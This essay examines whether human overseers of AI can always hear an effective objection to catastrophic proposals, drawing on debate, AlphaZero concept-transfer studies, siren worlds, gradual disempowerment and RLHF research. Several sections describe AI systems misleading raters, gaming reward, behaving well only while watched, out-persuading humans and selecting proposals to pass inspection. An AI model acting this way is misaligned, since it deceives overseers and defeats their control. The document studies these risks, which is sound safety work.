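A judge may have all the evidence and still lack the ideas needed to interpret it. Irving and colleagues discuss a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Two debaters can narrow their dispute to a single step, such as a claim about "left adjoints" and "forgetful functors". A judge who doesn't know these terms can still see that a conclusion follows from premises both debaters accept. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about this, and ask whether people are good at checking statements full of words they don't understand.

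The method works only for concepts that people can handle by fixed rules. Irving and colleagues warn that sophisticated arguments will also depend on concepts that the judge cannot understand and nobody can reduce to rules. They compare this to a judge who doesn't know how probabilistic reasoning works and so may be unable to combine several pieces of evidence correctly. More complex arguments might need forms of reasoning unfamiliar to everyone alive today. A debater would first have to convince the judge that the reasoning is sound, which might be impossible.

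In his essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky gives the example of an air conditioner. People in the thirteenth century could study a correct design and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on laws of physics they didn't know. Suppose it used chlorofluorocarbons, the coolants that damaged the ozone layer in the twentieth century. A critic could tell a thirteenth-century judge that the gas will rise into the sky and let through more of the sun's burning light. The judge would understand the claim but have no grounds to believe it without first spending years learning chemistry.

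A concept that takes years to teach poses a different problem from one that no human could ever understand. Suppose a judge would need ten years to learn enough to understand an objection, but the decision is due in three weeks. If every effective objection would take too long to teach, the existence claim is false for that judge and that deadline. The overseers can make it true by delaying the decision until the judge has learned enough, or by appointing a judge who already knows the subject. Neither would help if every effective objection depended on a concept beyond any human mind. Deutsch's view that people are universal explainers implies that there are no such concepts.

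The best evidence comes from games, where machines have been far better than people for years. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, still found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the program's internal representations. At least in chess, the program arrived at many of the ideas people already had, contrary to Yudkowsky's prediction in his essay that an AI's thoughts would be "utterly alien".

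The remaining ideas matter more for the hypothesis. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, and to teach them to grandmasters. AlphaZero represents each chess position internally as a long list of numbers, z. The researchers compared the line of play that it preferred with lines that it considered and rejected. They defined a concept as a list of weights v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that scores the preferred line at least as high at every step t:

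minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t.

Here z⁺ comes from the preferred line and z⁻ from a rejected one, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights. (For concepts that AlphaZero avoids, the inequality is reversed.) The researchers then tried to teach each candidate to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero and discarded the 97.6 per cent it could not learn. They also dropped 27.1 per cent of the rest, which human games could account for too well. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would have remained.

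Four grandmasters who held or had held world championship titles first tried puzzles based on these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. In one position, most players would press their attack on the black king, but AlphaZero pulls its queen back and slowly moves its pieces to the other side of the board. All four improved. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. Of the 13 concepts, they did better on eight, the same on three and worse on two.

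Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, since four people are a small sample and the lesson may only have prompted the players to look for strange moves. The result is still evidence that people can learn some of what a superhuman system knows. It is much weaker evidence that they can learn all of it, because the grandmasters saw only concepts that had passed the filters. The 97.6 per cent figure is not an estimate of how much is unteachable, because some or many of the rejected candidates were familiar ideas or fitted only one position. The failures on five concepts don't prove that those are unteachable either, because each grandmaster had seen only a few examples of each. The grandmasters were also among the best players in the world, whereas an overseer may be a beginner in the relevant field.

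AI could do some of the teaching. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Shah suggested that an assistant could inspect another AI's network and write a paragraph about each new concept it found, or rewrite the whole network as readable code. Yudkowsky replied that better insight would give people stronger evidence that their systems were planning to kill them, but no way to make the systems stop planning it. That is a serious problem for someone who wants a useful AI, but strong evidence of such a plan would still give an overseer a good objection to a single proposal.

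### A warning without reasons

An AI may also predict disaster from patterns it cannot put into words. The judge then sees a proposal that looks fine and a warning that it has, say, a 69 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe.

Such a number may have no short justification even if it is right. Suppose that one proposal in 10,000 is catastrophic and that the AI has noticed 10,000 independent signs of danger in this one. Each sign multiplies the odds of catastrophe by only 1.001, so a judge who looked at any one of them would rightly call it negligible. Together they multiply the odds by 1.001¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,900, which raises the chance of catastrophe from 0.01 per cent to about 69 per cent.

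Irving and colleagues recognise that a debate follows a single line of evidence, while many judgements combine a large number. They suggest that one debater could summarise the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary. They expect this to work when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition. Independent signs combine that way, because the logarithms of their factors add up. The panel could examine a hundred signs chosen at random and, if these were accurate, accept that the rest probably were too. But if many of the signs are the same fact in different forms, the true odds could be far lower, and checking individual signs at random would not reveal this.

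The panel could instead rely on the AI's record, as it might with a selective critic, but building such a record takes a long time. If the AI reviewed 30,000 good proposals without a false alarm, the panel could be 95 per cent confident that its false alarm rate on similar proposals was below 1 in 10,000. The AI would still have no record on new kinds of disaster.

People can sometimes acquire a machine's intuition without being given reasons, as the grandmasters did in the chess study. Nobody told them what the concepts were, and the researchers admitted that their own descriptions might not capture the concepts fully. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) looked for the same effect over several generations of learners. Human players started out equal in all-human and mixed human-machine populations, but the mixed populations earned more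 in each of the next four generations. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how human Go players have improved since AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, by breaking with traditional strategies. It adds that models can now explain their reasoning in English, which should make learning from them easier. But even a well-written explanation may differ from whatever produced the answer. And a player who tries a strange move and loses can play again, which isn't possible after a catastrophe.

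### Plans judged only by their goal

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, argues that overseers should expect most plans for very ambitious goals to be lethal. His example in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) is inventing fast whole-brain emulation, a quick computer simulation of a human brain. He considers a plan drawn at random from all the plans anyone could write down, with the odds weighted by length. If all we knew about the plan was that it would achieve this goal, he writes, carrying it out would very probably kill everyone.

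Bensinger's reason is that the goal is hard, so a successful plan usually involves gaining knowledge and abilities that are dangerous in themselves. A plan is also more likely to succeed if it gathers resources and removes threats. People's bodies, food and water are resources, and people are a threat because they might build a rival AI. The plan can therefore be dangerous even if nobody designed it with bad intentions. Bensinger allows that some plans for such goals are safe, but thinks the vast majority are not.

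Suppose he is right, and 999 of every 1,000 plans that would achieve the goal are lethal. If a panel approves one at random because it likes the goal, it has a 99.9 per cent chance of approving a lethal plan. All the plans share the same stated goal, so the panel can't use it to identify the safe one. A panel that knew these odds could reject all 1,000 plans and be right about 999 of them, but it would also reject the safe plan it wanted.

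This is a good reason to examine a plan's steps, but it is a poor counter-example to the hypothesis. Most of the lethal plans would take resources and power from people, so the familiar objection about losing control would apply to them. A critic would be unable to explain the danger only if the steps were also too alien or too well hidden to describe.

The argument also depends on how closely an AI's plans resemble random ones. Bensinger expects current methods to produce systems closer to random plans than to human planners "in the ways that matter", though he concedes in a footnote that neither is a particularly good approximation. One reader objected that a hunter-gatherer might have used the same reasoning to conclude that anything as complex as airlines or microchips would require enslaving or killing whoever stood in the way. Someone replied that the comparison fails because the people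 who built those industries had human values, which an AI might lack.

### Which candidates succeed?

| Candidate | Objection that might still work | Effect on the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions too long to read | The machines copy themselves and nothing stops them. | Makes the objection costly, since somebody must isolate and test the relevant part. |
| Many small changes | The total harm, or the few changes that are dangerous together | Makes it costly. The objection is useless if panels may not consider earlier approvals. |
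| Harm outside the evidence | Only "nobody can know", which is equally true of a matching good proposal | Refutes the hypothesis if no evidence can be obtained in time. |
| Concepts that are slow to teach | The full explanation, after lessons | Refutes it for a fixed deadline and judge. Otherwise makes it costly. |
| Concepts that nobody can teach | A plain statement of the outcome, if a test or a good record supports it | Would refute it where no such support exists, but assumes that such concepts exist. |
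| Warnings without reasons | The AI's record, or a random check of its evidence | Makes it costly, and assumes that the record applies to new kinds of disaster. |
| Random plans for ambitious goals | The steps that take power from people | Does not refute it, and assumes that AI plans resemble random ones. |

The hidden coin shows that the hypothesis does not hold for every conceivable proposal. It could still hold for all the catastrophic proposals that AI systems will actually make, but only if each one leaves some evidence within people's reach and depends on ideas that the judges, or someone they can appoint, could learn before the decision.

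## What if people understand the outcome but do not agree that it is bad?

A panel that has all the evidence and understands it can still approve a catastrophic proposal if its members do not think the outcome is bad. Suppose an AI proposes to take over every government in the world permanently. The panel is told, truthfully, that people will live longer, richer and safer lives, and that nobody will ever be able to overrule the AI or switch it off. The critic explains that the proposal is catastrophic because it would permanently end human control. Three of the five members reply that they already understood this and would gladly give up control in exchange for better lives.

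The critic has no hidden fact to reveal and can only argue about values. The objection hypothesis is true only if some such argument would change the panel's mind.

### Judgement in unfamiliar situations

Wei Dai, who writes on AI safety, compares human values to a machine-learning system. An image classifier can fail badly on pictures unlike those it was trained on, and a deliberate search can often find a normal-looking picture that it labels absurdly. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be more reliable. He suspects that they make sense only in a small range of situations and lead to more or less random judgements outside it. Even an AI that is trying to help could push people out of that range, for example by giving them great power faster than their moral thinking can adapt.

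Suppose an AI offers to scan everybody's brain, destroying it in the process, and run the copies on computers, where nobody ages. Billions of people may gain centuries of good life if the copies have experiences, but the proposal kills everyone if they have none. The judge may know exactly what the machines will do and still be unable to tell whether the copies have experiences, because they would insist that they were conscious either way. As with the hidden coin, the objection "the copies feel nothing" is equally convincing whether or not it is true. Unlike with the coin, a better instrument might not help, because the judge lacks an answer to a philosophical question.

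Shah thought the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it seems, because people can reason explicitly and notice when a case is strange. He expected quick, intuitive value judgements to be horribly wrong in new environments, but was not convinced that carefully considered ones would be. Dai agreed that this safeguard often works when other people try to exploit it, but cited Nazism and cults as cases where it failed. He doubted that it would work against a much more capable persuader.

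Christiano accepted that people judge badly in some situations, and that deliberating well is much harder than manipulating someone's values. He disagreed with Dai mainly about priorities. His work aims at an AI that tries to do what its user wants, and he allows that such an AI could still make a catastrophic moral mistake. They discussed an AI that runs simulations so detailed that the simulated people suffer, because it doesn't realise that its user would object. Christiano called this a kind of moral error that humans could make too, and did not count it as a failure of alignment. A judge who had never wondered whether simulated people can suffer might well approve the simulations.

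Christiano also suggested that an AI could answer to an idealised version of people, or to people in some safe environment, rather than to people as they are now. Those people might judge proposals better, but the objection hypothesis is about the people who actually approve them.

### Hard philosophical questions

Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, claims that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right. *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* lists five ways in which that might happen:

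1. People solve the important problems in advance and program the answers into the AI.
2. They come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that in.
3. The AI learns to do philosophy from people, or uses simulations of people to do it.
4. Everyone agrees to stop technological progress before colonising space, and people spend thousands or millions of years thinking.
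5. AIs stay under their users' control, enough users care about philosophy, and ignorance causes no disaster in the meantime.

Dai expects something to go wrong on each route because developers compete and coordinating is difficult. One reader called this an argument from lack of imagination. Dai answered that people's repeated failure to find an easy plan is evidence that the problem is hard.

Another reader suggested that avoiding bad futures might take much less philosophy than reaching the best possible one. Dai saw a significant chance of that but thought it unwise to rely on it. His concession is important for the objection hypothesis because overseers only have to recognise catastrophes, and they don't need a complete theory of ethics to reject the harmful coolant.

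An AI critic might supply some of the philosophy that overseers lack. The essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* treats this ability as important enough to discuss separately from the rest of alignment science. Shah hoped that if careful overseers told an AI they were worried about having their values corrupted, it would take care to avoid this. Dai objected that in a fast-moving world the AI might have to consult its overseers about many things, and the questions could corrupt them. Shah suggested that the AI could hold back risky questions until it and the overseers had worked out together which ones were safe. He also guessed that AI might narrow the gap between technical and philosophical progress, because humans are only just capable of philosophy and machines may have more room to improve on them there. He called these intuitions fragile and probably wrong. Dai feared that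 the gap would grow, partly because developers might neglect philosophical ability if the market pays more for technical ability.

### Wrongs that a whole society overlooks

History offers some evidence about how often people approve of terrible things that they fully understand. *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (Williams, 2015) defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing that involves many members of a society. Its main examples are slavery and the Holocaust. Williams thinks that modern Western societies are probably committing one without knowing it.

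One of Williams's reasons is that just about every earlier society had a serious moral blind spot, and hundreds of generations believed they had the right values. The Romans congratulated themselves on having abolished human sacrifice while they crucified people and kept slaves. Williams says he is not a historian, but he suspects many people who did such things sincerely believed in them.

Williams's other reason is that a society can go wrong in many ways. Suppose that we are 95 per cent sure of each of 15 independent claims, such as that our treatment of animals is acceptable. The chance that all 15 are true is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46 per cent, so there is about a 54 per cent chance that at least one is false. This result depends on how the possible errors are related. Williams points out that some exclude each other, such as punishing criminals too harshly and too leniently. If all 15 errors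 excluded each other, the chance that we have made one would rise to 75 per cent. But if all 15 claims relied on the same moral reasoning and were true or false together, the chance would be 5 per cent. Williams also assumes that a society's moral beliefs can be false even if everyone in it shares them, and he addresses the article to readers who accept this.

If he is right, the overseers of an AI will probably have blind spots too. If a Roman panel were deciding whether to approve a permanent, escape-proof system of slavery, a critic could warn that millions of people would remain slaves forever, but the panel would already know that. A bigger panel would not necessarily help. If each of five members independently had a 10 per cent chance of missing a flaw, all five would miss it only once in 100,000 cases, but people who learned the same values from the same society may all miss the same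 flaw.

The critic might still persuade a panel with mistaken values by arguing that the panel may be wrong about slavery, as earlier societies were wrong about human sacrifice, and that the proposal would make the mistake permanent. Williams makes a similar argument about the Corwin Amendment, which the US Congress passed in 1861 to try to avert civil war. If the states had ratified it, the federal government could never have abolished slavery, and no later amendment could have changed that. Williams writes that even supporters of slavery should have recognised that they might be wrong. Congress passed the amendment even though its text was plain.

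Williams recommends policies that are easy to reverse, such as laws that expire unless people renew them. But an objection to permanence also counts against good permanent changes, including an irrevocable ban on slavery. Refusing everything is not safe either. Williams notes that a society which tried to minimise its effect on the world might fail in its duty to help others, and would learn nothing that could improve its behaviour.

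### Giving up influence one step at a time

The panel that reviewed the world government could at least read the whole exchange on one page, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control without anyone proposing it. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them, and AI could put most governments in that position.

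Companies replace their staff with AI because it is cheaper. The government then collects more of its revenue from AI profits and less from wages, so it has less reason to educate its citizens or consult them. Companies use their growing profits to win support for further automation. This can happen without any AI seeking power, and everyone who approves a step has a good reason for that step.

A running total can reveal the danger when small harms add up, but people could see the total and still disagree about whether it is harmful. Suppose that each of 300 proposals raises average income by 0.5 per cent and cuts the share of important decisions that people make by 1 per cent of its current level. After all 300, average income is about 4.5 times as high, and the share of important decisions that people make has fallen to about 5 per cent of its starting level. A critic could show the panel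 both figures at any point, and a panel that cares mainly about income would keep approving proposals.

Kulveit and colleagues use the term relative disempowerment for a milder outcome, in which people stay comfortable but lose their share of influence. They describe a culture in which AI companions serve as friends, advisers and therapists as "not obviously bad in and of itself", although people would be far less able to steer it. In the more severe outcome, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford food, land or energy even while the economy booms. Anyone could see why that is bad, but by then people might be unable to do anything about it.

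The panel's values may also change over time. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI would increasingly shape culture, which shapes what people want. The members of the panel that reviews the three-hundredth proposal may have grown up with AI companions, and may be content with a world that the first panel would have rejected.

Some critics doubt that gradual human disempowerment by AI would be bad. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that people are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so refusing to hand control to an aligned AI could be a grave mistake. It argues that a handover might even increase people's effective control, so the dispute is partly about what control means. It also asks why people could not deal with the problems as they emerge, and guesses that such scenarios are ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned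 AI. Another reader of Kulveit and colleagues suggested that gradual, peaceful disempowerment could be good from an impartial ethical perspective. Either that reader is right and permanent loss of human control is not always catastrophic, or a well-informed judge has heard a clear objection to a catastrophe and rejected it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks people would resist more than these scenarios assume. He objects that the scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out the conflict and organised resistance that have redirected technologies in the past. He argues that people respond to what they believe about a technology, much as customers who expect a bank to fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Fear of advanced AI could therefore cause upheaval before the AI arrives. That makes an unopposed slide into a bad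 outcome less likely, but people who act on mistaken beliefs could also block good proposals.

Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to be difficult because those who refuse to use AI will lose out to those who accept it. In a comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the team argued that such collective problems might remain even if everybody had a fully aligned AI representative. In an arms race between local governments, for instance, more capable diplomats might only invent cleverer threats. The commenter was not certain, and thought this depended on whether cooperation gets easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together.

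### Bad by whose standard?

Whether these cases refute the objection hypothesis depends on what "bad" means. If a bad proposal is one the judge would reject now, knowing all the relevant facts, the hypothesis is almost true by definition, because stating those facts is the objection. Only factual difficulties remain, such as missing evidence or an explanation that takes too long. But by this definition the Roman panel makes no mistake, and a divided panel gets no answer until someone decides whose opinion counts. An AI could even make a bad proposal good by changing the judge's values.

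"Bad" could instead mean whatever the judge would reject after long and careful thought. By this standard, slavery was bad for the Romans too, provided that they would eventually have rejected it. The critic then has three weeks to bring the panel to a conclusion that might otherwise take it generations. Dai thinks that humanity will probably need at least a hundred years to settle the important questions, and that perhaps only a small fraction of people would ever reach the right answers. Reflection can also lead people astray. One reader of Dai's work trusted instinct more, because someone can reason their way to a grand theory that requires killing a whole class of people while still feeling instinctively that it is wrong.

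Finally, some things may be bad whatever anyone thinks or would come to think, as Williams assumes. In that case a judge could reflect forever and still be wrong. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, examine arguments that cast doubt on human values because of their evolutionary origins. If people hold certain values because those values helped their ancestors to reproduce, they might hold them whether or not the values are correct. Dale and Saad find that such arguments raise problems even for stating what it means to align AI with the right values. The arguments also make the objection hypothesis very hard to test, since an experimenter could only compare the judge's moral opinion with somebody else's.

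| Proposal | Judge's present opinion | Judge's opinion after reflection | Independent standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harmful coolant | Bad. The facts are enough. | Bad. The facts are enough. | Bad on almost any view. The facts are enough. |
| Permanent slavery, before a Roman panel | Not bad, so the hypothesis requires no objection. | Bad if the panel would come to reject it. The critic must speed that up. | Bad if slavery is wrong whatever people think. Perhaps no argument would persuade the panel. |
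| Permanent AI government, before a divided panel | No answer until someone decides whose opinion counts | Depends on whether the members would come to agree | Good or bad whatever the panel decides |
| Copying brains and destroying the originals | The panel may have no settled opinion. | Depends on whether thought can settle what has experiences | Mass death if the copies feel nothing, even if nobody can show it |

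### Catastrophes that almost nobody defends

Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that almost everybody thinks human extinction or a violent seizure of power by AI would be terrible, and these are the catastrophes that writers on AI risk discuss most. Such outcomes are bad by all three standards, so the critic faces only the difficulties of fact and understanding that also arise with the coolant and the self-copying machines.

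This reply removes a large part of the problem, including most of the cases in which an AI would have to hide its intentions. It does not cover cases where people give up control peacefully, proposals that make present values permanent, or harm to minds whose moral status is uncertain. Restricting the hypothesis to death and violence would make it more plausible, but it would then offer no protection in these other cases.

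Disagreement about values can also return when extinction is only a risk. Williams repeats a remark by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that a one-year delay in curing old age would lead to more deaths than there are people in Canada, now about 40 million. Suppose an AI offers the cure two years early, with a 1 per cent chance that it kills all 8 billion people alive. Waiting would lead to more than 80 million deaths, while accepting the offer would cause 80 million on average. A panel member who counts only people now alive could vote to approve, while one who also counts everyone who might be born later would vote to reject, even though both accept the same figures and think extinction would be terrible.

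## What happens when proposals are selected for looking good?

A panel may judge ordinary proposals very well and still fail on an AI's proposals, because the AI can choose which ones to send. Suppose the panel would wrongly approve one in every 1,000 harmful coolants, and an AI drafts 100,000 of them. If the AI submits one at random, the panel has a 99.9 per cent chance of rejecting it. If the AI can predict the panel's verdicts and submits only the drafts that will pass, it sends about 100, and the panel approves them all. Testing the panel on randomly chosen coolants would not reveal this problem.

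The objection hypothesis covers every catastrophic proposal. If it were true of only nearly all of them, that would be little reassurance once an AI searches for proposals that overseers will approve. Suppose that one catastrophic proposal in a million has no effective objection. An AI that considers n catastrophic proposals finds at least one such exception with probability 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ, which is about 0.01 per cent for 100 proposals and more than 99.99 per cent for ten million. An exception too rare to turn up in ordinary review can therefore become the usual case under such a search.

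### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

Stuart Armstrong (2014), in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, imagines an evil superintelligent AI that designs future worlds and shows them to people, each with a plan for bringing it about. The AI's builders have made it carry out every step honestly, so it can do harm only through the worlds it chooses to show. It would look for a siren world, which seems irresistible but hides terrible features. In Armstrong's example, the world looks strange and frightening at first. As the inspector explores it, he seems to learn what he really values, and each doubt turns into further confirmation that the world is good. The world also contains suffering, but in parts too complex for him to examine.

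The AI can find a bad world that passes inspection because any inspection is far simpler than the world being inspected. Armstrong's "inspection criteria" include people's values and every question, summary and clever trap they might use. The AI has to meet those criteria but can choose everything else about the world freely. Adding a check doesn't solve the problem, because the AI will then look for worlds that pass that check too.

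Armstrong then considers what happens without an evil AI. If siren worlds are possible, a search through all possible worlds will come across them even if nobody designed them. Good worlds might greatly outnumber them, since it seems easier to be happy than to fake it, and a siren world needs both the suffering and the machinery to conceal it. Armstrong accepts that a search might therefore be more likely to find a good world than a siren world. But a search for the most attractive world also favours what he calls marketing worlds, in which nobody has hidden anything but everything serves appearances. Puppets that spent all day saying they were happy, in case somebody was watching, would score higher than people who really are happy and don't do this.

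The harmful coolant could reach the panel if an AI searched millions of molecules for the cleanest result on a ninety-day test. The search would discard molecules that do harm quickly but keep those that do harm slowly, even if the AI had no wish to harm anybody.

### How far to search

In the discussion of his post, Armstrong supposed that one world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is a siren or marketing world. Under these assumptions, if people choose the most attractive world a search finds, what they get depends on the size of the search.

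| Worlds searched | Acceptable worlds expected | Deceptive worlds expected | Most attractive world found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻³⁰ | Almost surely neither kind |
| 10¹¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | Almost surely acceptable |
| 10¹³⁰ | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁰ | Deceptive |

A commenter questioned why a small search should be safer, since there are 10²⁰ acceptable worlds for each deceptive one however large the search is. Armstrong answered that it depends on how people choose. If they pick at random among the worlds that pass inspection, the commenter is right, and the chance of a deceptive one is about 1 in 10²⁰. If they pick the most attractive, they will choose a deceptive world whenever the search has found one, however many acceptable worlds it has also found. He agreed with another reader that taking the first acceptable world is better than limiting the size of the search.

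The commenter accepted this but replied that the world that looks best need not be worse than average in other ways. If appearance and quality are unrelated among the worlds that pass, the most attractive one should be of average quality. Armstrong's pessimism about marketing worlds therefore requires that a world give up some real quality to look perfect. The puppet example gives a reason to think such trade-offs exist, but it doesn't show how common they are.

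Another reader objected that nobody can search through whole universes. Armstrong replied that people may one day ask an AI to simulate the results of its choice, glance at them, and approve or reject the choice. He considered this closer to the original siren world problem than to a search. He also suggested limiting the options. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions lead to 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible futures, which is too few to include a deceptive one by chance. This works only if none of the options was itself selected for winning approval. An overseer who receives a single proposal from a capable AI can't assume that, since the AI may have rejected a vast number of alternatives first.

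### Training on human ratings

Long before an AI makes any proposal, its training can select for proposals that look good. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate an AI's outputs, a second model called a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and training adjusts the AI to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

Suppose an AI can answer questions in a plain or a persuasive style, and is right half the time in both. Raters approve 90 per cent of right answers in either style, but 40 per cent of plain wrong answers and 70 per cent of persuasive wrong ones. Overall, they approve 65 per cent of plain answers and 80 per cent of persuasive ones, so training favours persuasion. Training would still favour persuasion if persuasive answers were right only 40 per cent of the time, because raters would approve 78 per cent of them.

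Yudkowsky holds that an AI which perfectly maximised human ratings would kill the raters. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Eli Tyre asks another researcher why. Tyre accepts that training rewards every misrepresentation the raters miss and punishes every one they catch, which gradually makes the deception more sophisticated, but he asks why a slightly inaccurate reward should be fatal. The other researcher answers that errors are harmless if they are small everywhere. The danger comes from situations in which ratings are wildly wrong, which a powerful AI would seek out because they offer the highest scores. For example, it might lock the raters into mechanical suits that press the thumbs-up button.

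Tyre objects that training would punish that sort of behaviour. His partner replies that an AI that understood its training well would behave well in a simulation, because the real raters outside are watching, and would stop once it could reach them. Tyre is only partly convinced, because an AI might learn simple lessons such as "don't hurt people" before it understands how the ratings work, and those lessons might last. Neither of them has an experiment that would settle this.

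A commenter on the dialogue thinks that even hard selection can turn out well. In the commenter's model, the rating is U = V + X, where V is an output's true value and X is the raters' error. If V and X are independent and extreme values of V are more common than extreme errors, the outputs with the highest ratings are also extremely good. Another reader doubts that V and X are independent, since the tricks that fool raters may replace real value.

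Suppose V varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and one output in a million, regardless of its V, contains a trick that adds 100 to its rating. The best-rated of 100 outputs almost certainly contains no trick and has a V of about 2.5. The best-rated of ten million almost certainly contains one and has a V of only about 1.5, although the best output without a trick has a V above 5. That winner is still better than average, but it would be terrible if the trick works by hiding harm, or if the typical plan is lethal, as Bensinger believes of plans for very ambitious goals.

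The speakers in the dialogue agree that the problem would mostly disappear if raters knew everything. Tyre suggests that knowing everything the AI knows might be enough, and his partner answers "maybe". A critic who found every flaw during training would therefore protect the panel from individual proposals and also keep the AI from gaining by learning to mislead.

### An experiment with misled raters

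Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens without anyone intending it. They used two small models, now long out of date, one that answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another that wrote programs. They hired 35 experienced readers to judge the answers and ten engineering and computer science students to judge the programs. The readers had three minutes per answer and could see the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

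RLHF hardly improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their work more often, by 6 to 9 percentage points for answers and 14 for programs. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41 to 65 per cent with one reward model and from 47 to 70 per cent with another. For wrong programs it rose from 30 to 48 per cent. The question-answering model invented convincing statistics and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled programs that failed the full set of tests but passed the three to five simple tests the students thought of.

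Researchers often cited this as proof that ordinary training teaches models to mislead. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training was very unusual. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward only answers that sounded right. The model that answered the questions saw such a short piece of each passage that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions were unanswerable. Chandna and colleagues switched to a newer model, gave both models the full text and let the answering model reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, and they found no sign that it was exploiting the reward model.

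The researchers who repeated the study tested only one of its three set-ups and did not use human judges. When they removed the full text again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but the exploitation did not return. The original result may therefore depend on several details. The researchers don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in commercial systems that learned from users' feedback. In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original team defended leaving out the passage as realistic, because people with little time can't check every answer against a long document.

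Both sides may be right about different cases. When raters can check the facts, telling the truth is a good way to win their approval, and the repaired experiment suggests that training then teaches the AI to be truthful. The original set-up is a poor model of ordinary training but a fairly good model of a panel that can't check what happens in year thirty, since an AI gains nothing by being right about evidence its raters never see.

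### How persuasive AI systems are now

Wen's models learned to mislead by accident, whereas *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how well much stronger models persuade when asked to. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points more than the control conversations did.

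| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours on paid research. Many then practised against the AI for about eight more, and it still beat them by 4.1 points. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a human. Those limits cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People could barely tell when they were hearing falsehoods, and their feeling that a persuader had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were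 inaccurate.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers by 7 pence, compared with the control conversation.

None of these people were reviewing a plan that might kill them, and they had neither pay for finding faults nor a critic to help them. Most political questions also have no answer that a test could confirm. Moving a few points on a scale is much less than changing a vote, although 48 per cent of those who first opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans. The AI's lead was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that a misaligned AI might persuade the people who audit it, but they did not test this.

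The study is more informative about the AI's reply to an objection. In the coolant case, the panel understood the warning about build-up but accepted a reasonable-sounding answer that it couldn't check. A sound objection is less likely to prevail when a system can produce dozens of such answers in seconds and listeners rarely notice the false ones. A critic with the same abilities could restore some balance, which is the idea behind debate.

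The effects had also faded when the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A panel that voted again months later might therefore correct some of its mistakes, but only if nobody had yet acted on the first vote.

### Is a disguise harder than a plan?

Optimists point out that devising a plan that both causes a catastrophe and looks like what people asked for should take more ability than devising one that does only one of these. Suppose an AI needs an ability of 60, on an invented scale, to devise a working catastrophic plan and 80 to devise one that also passes inspection. While its ability is between 60 and 80, its catastrophic proposals would fail inspection, and people would have a warning. That period lasts 20 months if ability rises by one point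 a month, but only two months if it rises by ten.

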